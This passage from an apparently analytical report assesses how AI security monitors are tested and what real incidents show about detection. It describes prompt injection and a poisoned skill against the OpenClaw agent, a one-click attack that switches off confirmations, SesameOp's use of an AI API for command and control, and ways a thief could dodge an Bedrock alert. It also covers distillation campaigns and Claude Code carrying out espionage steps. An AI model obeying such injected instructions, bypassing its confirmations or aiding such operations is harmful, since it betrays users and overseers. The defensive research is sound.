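MITRE publishes the results but doesn't rank the vendors, so they can advertise their most flattering numbers. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several boasted of 100% detection and coverage. Sophos claimed 100% detection. Forrester notes that Sophos and Trend Micro each generated hundreds of alerts, although many had medium or low ratings and the console may suppress some.

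A figure of 100% covers only the sub-steps that MITRE chose, not every way of carrying out a technique. NetSPI raised this objection about an earlier round. It applies more to the advertising than to the test, because MITRE's results show how a product handled each step.

### Tests of AI monitors so far

MITRE doesn't appear to have run such an evaluation for AI monitors. The closest public project is the testing company SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing products that inspect a model's inputs, outputs and retrieved documents. The planned attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection, disguised prompts, attempts to extract the model's standing instructions, and floods of requests. SecureIQLab also plans to measure false positives and assess logging, alerts and connections to analysts' other tools.

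SecureIQLab says the 32 scenarios in its test plan map to OWASP's list of LLM risks and to ATLAS. The plan's aims and threat categories follow OWASP, so the results may be more informative about those risks than about individual ATLAS techniques. The plan excludes products that only protect agents, and some scenarios don't involve an attacker, such as one that tests whether a product notices invented academic references.

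A few scenarios could also make the monitor appear to stop attacks that another part of the system blocked. One tests whether the application properly encodes web code that the model has written. If it does, the attack fails whatever the monitor does.

AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for security testing, lists the test as *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), with a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July 2026. The test should have produced results by now, but no published results have been found.

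In March 2026, another testing company, NSS Labs (2026), announced a second programme, which would evaluate AI guardrails. It said that nobody had yet independently validated these products through standardised testing. Waibl and colleagues' benchmark is a partial exception, but it tested how filters classify text, not whether a deployed product alerts an analyst. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the NSS Labs white paper on how to test guardrails. Because AWS and Microsoft sell such products, it will matter who chooses the attacks used in the tests.

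Tests of endpoint products are a useful model for reporting the results. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) evaluates detection at each stage of an attack, the quality of the telemetry, and how clearly the product combines alerts into an incident. A buyer of an AI monitor would want results on all three.

### What an adequate test would report

The table shows what a useful report might contain, with invented results for the brochure attack. The testers plant the instruction in a brochure, an email and a web page, using three wordings for each, and run every version ten times.

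| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Technique and variants | Indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), nine variants, 90 runs |
| Whether the attack worked | The assistant sent the stolen data in 31 runs |
| Telemetry available | Full model input and tool calls, linked by request; no operating-system events |
| Detections and alerts | The product detected 27 of the 31 successful attacks and delivered alerts for 24 |
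| Delay | Alerts arrived a median of 40 seconds after the email left |
| False alarms | 12 alerts on 20,000 ordinary requests |
| Product settings | Version, test date, default policy, blocking switched off |

In this example, three detections never reached an analyst, which points to a fault in the alerting rather than the detector. The alerts came too late to prevent the theft, though an analyst could still suspend the assistant. The product would deliver alerts for 77% of successful attacks and 0.06% of ordinary requests, so if one request in 10,000 were a successful attack, about 11% of the alerts would be real.

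Testers have to record whether each attack worked because a language model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. If the assistant ignores the hidden line, no stolen data leaves, and a monitor that reads only tool calls has nothing to detect. Counting that run as a miss would understate the monitor's detection rate. If an attack works 10% of the time, testers need 29 attempts for about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁹). They could also choose a model that follows injected instructions more often, which MITRE's chatbot scenarios would allow, or replay recorded tool calls.

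A product that can block attacks should be tested once with blocking off and once with it on. If it blocks the injection in the model's input, the later steps of the attack never happen, and testers can't tell whether the tool-call monitor works. They can test each detector with blocking off, and turn it on to see what the customer would experience, including whether a blocked attack produces an alert.

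The ordinary requests should resemble the buyer's own traffic, since false-positive rates vary widely between settings. A monitor that relies on a baseline also needs time to learn it before the attack starts. Khilar's monitors for model extraction compare accounts with the previous month's traffic, so a two-day product trial couldn't test them properly.

Testers should keep some attack variants secret until the test, or vendors could train their detectors on the exact wording. They can publish the variants afterwards so that others can repeat the test. Results also go out of date. NetSPI says it has heard many stories of a well-known product blocking a researcher's action, then allowing the same action a week later. A buyer should therefore rerun at least a small set of attacks after each update to the monitor, the model or the agent's tools.

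## Evidence from real attacks and practitioner surveys

Reports of real attacks could show whether monitors work outside a test, but only if they include who noticed the attack, from what signal, after how long, and whether AI-specific monitoring played a part. Most published reports leave out at least one of these details. In the cases below, AI-specific monitoring seems to have helped mainly when the company that runs a model was watching its own traffic. None of the reports describes an alert from a monitor that a customer had bought to protect an AI system.

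### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' computers without continuous human oversight. An investigation by MITRE (2026) covers four attacks on it from early this year, and each now has an ATLAS case study:

- On 25 January, a security researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces that were open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by typing requests into the chat.
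- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a poisoned "skill", an add-on with a hidden malicious prompt, on a site where developers share them. By exploiting API flaws they reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made the skill look trustworthy.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer. The attack took milliseconds.
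- On 3 February, HiddenLayer demonstrated the web-page injection mentioned at the start of this report. It planted lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

Researchers found or staged all four cases, so nobody had to detect an intruder. MITRE mentions no monitor alerts, but nothing indicates that the researchers had a monitor running, so the lack of alerts doesn't show that monitors failed. The cases are more useful for deciding what to test monitors against. For example, a monitor on the computer could check for a change to the agent's confirmation setting or a command that runs outside the container. It would have to be fast to stop the one-click attack. AEGIS, the system-call monitor described earlier, took about 500 milliseconds to detect each of its test attacks.

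MITRE combined the steps from these cases into a graph. It recommends treating the most frequent techniques as the most likely vulnerabilities and using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. But the graph shows what a few researchers tried over ten days, and criminals might prefer simpler techniques, such as guessing passwords.

MITRE rates most of the techniques in its table "demonstrated", but rates supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools "realized". These maturity ratings cover a technique's use anywhere, so criminals haven't necessarily used a "realized" technique against OpenClaw.

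MITRE's wording makes it hard to tell research from crime. Its report calls the cases "incidents" and refers to techniques that adversaries rely on. Sundar's announcement of the report, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026), uses the same language. *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Adversa AI, goes further and calls the cases "four confirmed attack cases". Someone who read only the blog post could reasonably think that criminals had attacked four victims.

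### SesameOp and the assistant that never answered

SesameOp was part of a real espionage operation. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the company's incident responders discovered this malware in July 2025, when the intruders had already been in the victim's network for several months. The attackers used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, as a mailbox:

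1. The malware ran inside a Microsoft Visual Studio program and connected to OpenAI with a key stored in its own files.
2. It read the list of assistants in the account. The description "SLEEP" meant that it should wait, and "Payload" meant that a command was ready.
3. It fetched the encrypted command, deleted the message and the assistant, and ran the command on the victim's computer.
4. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message, and created an assistant with the description "Result" so that the attackers could find it.

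None of this required a language model to answer a question, so a filter that checks prompts and answers would have found only encrypted text in a message store. OpenAI reviewed the account, found only limited API calls, and disabled the account and its key.

The responders found SesameOp by conventional means. After discovering Visual Studio tools that loaded tampered libraries, they searched for other tools that loaded unusual libraries and found SesameOp in one of the resulting files. The endpoint alert that Microsoft lists for this attack is also based on how the library loads, and unrelated activity can trigger it.

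Microsoft also published a search that counts each program's connections to OpenAI's API. It could expose a program that has no reason to contact OpenAI, although many programs on a developer's computer may have a reason to. Elastic's rule for AI tools that contact unfamiliar domains would probably have missed SesameOp, because in that attack an ordinary program contacted a familiar AI domain.

*SesameOp*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry, classifies the case as an incident and lists one step with one technique, under Command and Control. ATLAS therefore counts it as a real attack, although the attackers used an AI service to control ordinary computers and didn't attack an AI system. Anyone citing the number of ATLAS incidents as evidence of attacks on AI should check for cases like this one.

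### Stolen access to models

Criminals also steal companies' access keys to AI models so that they can use the models at someone else's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a black market in these keys. Attackers regularly steal them from One API and New API, two tools popular with people who face national censorship, by exploiting known weaknesses such as default passwords and missing rate limits.

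The same report describes Xanthorox, a toolkit whose sellers advertised it on underground forums as a private, custom-built model for hacking. It actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to Xanthorox but doesn't say how it first noticed them, how long they had been active, or whether the sellers used stolen keys.

A cloud customer whose key is stolen has different evidence. Elastic's rule for this situation, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), raises an alert if someone uses a long-term access key to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate software on Bedrock uses temporary credentials, so Elastic considers this combination unusual and rates the rule as low-noise. A developer trying Bedrock for the first time could still set it off.

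A thief could avoid the alert by waiting 16 minutes, or by skipping the list and running a model whose name is already public. Without an alert, some owners may first learn of the theft from their bill. The rule has two ATLAS tags, AML.T0007 (Discover AI Artifacts) and AML.T0040 (AI Model Inference API Access), but it uses an ordinary cloud log of who called what. Elastic doesn't report how many thefts the rule has caught.

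### The extraction campaigns of 2026

The most detailed reports of attacks on AI models concern model extraction, which providers usually call distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
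|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, network infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. Elastic's probing rule triggers at 500 calls in an hour, so an account that spread 700 over a few days would not trigger it. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with other customers' requests. Khilar's experiments showed that similar padding makes a campaign much harder to detect from text.

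The prompts still formed a pattern. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic also had evidence that Khilar's text-only monitors lacked, including payment methods, IP addresses and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. These signals were probably important, because Khilar's monitors were unreliable when the attacker held only a small share of the accounts. However, Anthropic mostly describes how it identified the culprits and doesn't say which signal first revealed each campaign.

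It is also unclear how quickly Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign. Anthropic gives no start or detection dates, so the delay could have been days or months. It says the campaign was still active when it was detected, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Anthropic has built classifiers for extraction patterns and tools that look for coordinated accounts, so AI-specific monitoring probably played a part. It publishes no error rates for these classifiers and tools. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls. The announcement includes no raw records that would let outsiders check the accusations.

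Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the clearest claim of immediate detection. Someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. One instruction demanded that the "thinking content" be in the user's main language. Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

Google doesn't say whether "real time" means after the tenth prompt or the ninety-thousandth, or how many legitimate customers its systems flagged. A false alarm could harm a customer even without a ban, because Google says some of its defences can degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers.

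Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That range is wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much harvested data as a 99% cut. The estimate also depends on how much of the harvesting Anthropic can see, and the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to them.

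### Who noticed

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Delay | Part played by AI-specific monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The researchers themselves | None reported | Not applicable | None reported |
| SesameOp | Incident responders | Unusual libraries in Visual Studio tools | Months after the break-in | None reported |
| Xanthorox | Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Extraction from Claude | Anthropic | Prompt patterns and links between accounts | Not stated; one campaign was still active | Probable |
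| Extraction from Gemini | Google | Not stated; possibly the repeated instruction | "Real time" | Yes, according to Google |

In both cases where AI-specific monitoring helped or probably helped, the model's provider detected an extraction campaign. A provider can compare all its customers and check their payment details. A company that rents a model and buys a monitor for it sees only its own traffic, so the providers' success is weak evidence of how well that company's monitor would work.

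The table also contains no case of a monitor catching a criminal's prompt injection. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because vendors and researchers have put much of their effort into detecting that attack. Such detections may happen without being reported, because companies have little reason to publicise routine ones.

### What the case records leave out

EC-Council counted 57 case studies in ATLAS, but nobody appears to have published how many of those attacks a monitor detected. Maturity levels don't show this, because MITRE assigns them to techniques, not case studies. The label "incident" or "exercise" separates real attacks from demonstrations, but it doesn't show how anyone noticed them.

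The summary fields in PromptRiskDB's copy of the SesameOp entry list the type of case, the target, the attacker, the tactic, and the number of steps, techniques and linked software flaws, but not how the responders found the malware. Anyone counting detections would have to check the original reports, which often omit this information too.

Even a complete count could be badly misleading, because an attack that nobody notices can't become a case study. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks. Monitors catch 10, people notice another 5 in other ways, and 85 go unnoticed. If all 15 known attacks enter the catalogue, monitors will appear to have caught 10 of 15, or 67%, although their recall was 10%. In general, if monitors catch M attacks, people find O others and U remain unnoticed, then

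apparent recall = M / (M + O), and actual recall = M / (M + O + U).

Nobody knows how many attacks go unnoticed, and those attacks probably differ from the ones that are noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google used several hacking groups' "operational security failures" to disrupt their misuse of Gemini. Groups that make fewer such mistakes are less likely to appear in its reports.

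Researchers' demonstrations distort the record differently. Researchers want to show something new and publish what works, so unusual attacks on popular products are overrepresented. Defenders can use these demonstrations to anticipate what might come next, but they are a poor guide to how often criminals use each technique.

Companies also choose which real cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It says that these cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and says this is not unusual for the genre.

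Published cases selected this way may understate how well monitors handle common attacks, because people have little reason to write a case study when a filter blocks an ordinary jailbreak. MITRE invites organisations to submit incidents to a sharing database, which could bring in more ordinary cases. The reports would be more useful if they recorded how the victim noticed the attack and which monitors had been running.

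### What a provider can learn from banned accounts

The largest published dataset of this kind concerns attacks carried out with AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They worked as follows:

1. Anthropic identified the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its staff.
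2. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to map it to ATT&CK.
3. For each account, they produced a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.
4. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

This produced 13,873 observed actions across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, including sub-techniques. Accounts averaged about 17 actions each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" is probably one technique seen in one account, not a single command or attack.

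The results show how much a provider can reconstruct from its own records. For example, 560 of the accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Attackers normally do this before they reach the victim's network, so the victim's monitors can't see it. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement (going from one computer to another inside a network), and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

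The study also found that the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), which is a reason to be wary of counting techniques. One group, GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100 for an espionage campaign in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out many steps by itself. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The automation that linked the steps set the group apart, and ATT&CK has no technique number for it.

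These scores depend partly on Anthropic's judgement, since they draw on its safety classifiers and Claude's grading of each user's skill. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute much of this rise to a real change in how attackers use AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

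The study provides little evidence about detecting attacks on AI systems, because Claude was the attackers' tool and the victims were mostly other people's computers and networks. Readers also can't calculate Anthropic's recall from it, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues don't report how many users Anthropic banned by mistake, how long the accounts had been active, or how many of them the automated safeguards found without human help.

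The researchers note that all 13,873 actions fit existing ATT&CK categories. This doesn't show that ATT&CK is complete, because they were extracting techniques to map them to ATT&CK.

Some misuse also leaves little evidence for a provider to detect. HONESTCUE, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in September 2025, sends Gemini a prompt to write a short program that downloads and runs another file. Google's researchers think the prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know that malware sent it. They studied HONESTCUE using malware samples that contained the prompts.

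### What practitioners monitor

Incident reports don't show how many organisations monitor their machine learning systems. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning, and 77% said they monitor their deployed systems. The survey covered monitoring in general, including accuracy, speed and cost, so the 77% may include people who don't watch for attacks.

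The 91 respondents weren't a random sample. The researchers recruited 63 through social media and direct messages on LinkedIn, and accepted 28 more from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. The respondents came from 11 countries, with 35% in Pakistan, 23% in Australia and 20% in the United States, and two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

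People who monitor their systems may also be more willing to answer questions about monitoring. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and others, which found that most models in use are not monitored. Both results could be true, because a practitioner who monitors one important model may leave several others unmonitored.

Of the 91 respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% checked manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined methods. Respondents relied heavily on statistical performance measures and simple thresholds, such as an alert when accuracy falls or answers take too long. These can catch an attack that disrupts the service, but a successful prompt injection like the one in the brochure example may not change accuracy or response time.

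Security and privacy violations made up 11% of the problems that respondents described, compared with 38% for poor model performance. Respondents' security tools included scanners, systems that collect security logs, and Amazon's web application firewall, though such firewalls generally miss prompt injections.

Respondents were also slow to deal with problems. 16% usually identified and fixed one in less than a day, 44% needed one or two days, and about 40% needed three days or more. These times cover every kind of fault and include the repair, so they don't show how quickly teams detect attacks. Still, a team that needs two days to deal with a fault is unlikely to stop an agent that sends data out within seconds.

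About a third of the respondents answered a question about the difficulties of monitoring. Their most common complaint was the extra work and cost, including fatigue from false alarms, followed by the complexity of setting up monitors and choosing thresholds. Some who worked with generative AI monitored it by hand because they couldn't find suitable automated tools.

Published work on monitoring has a similar emphasis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic papers, articles and other publications, found that model performance and drift (changes in the data that make a model less accurate) receive much more attention and have more mature tools than the responsible use of machine learning.
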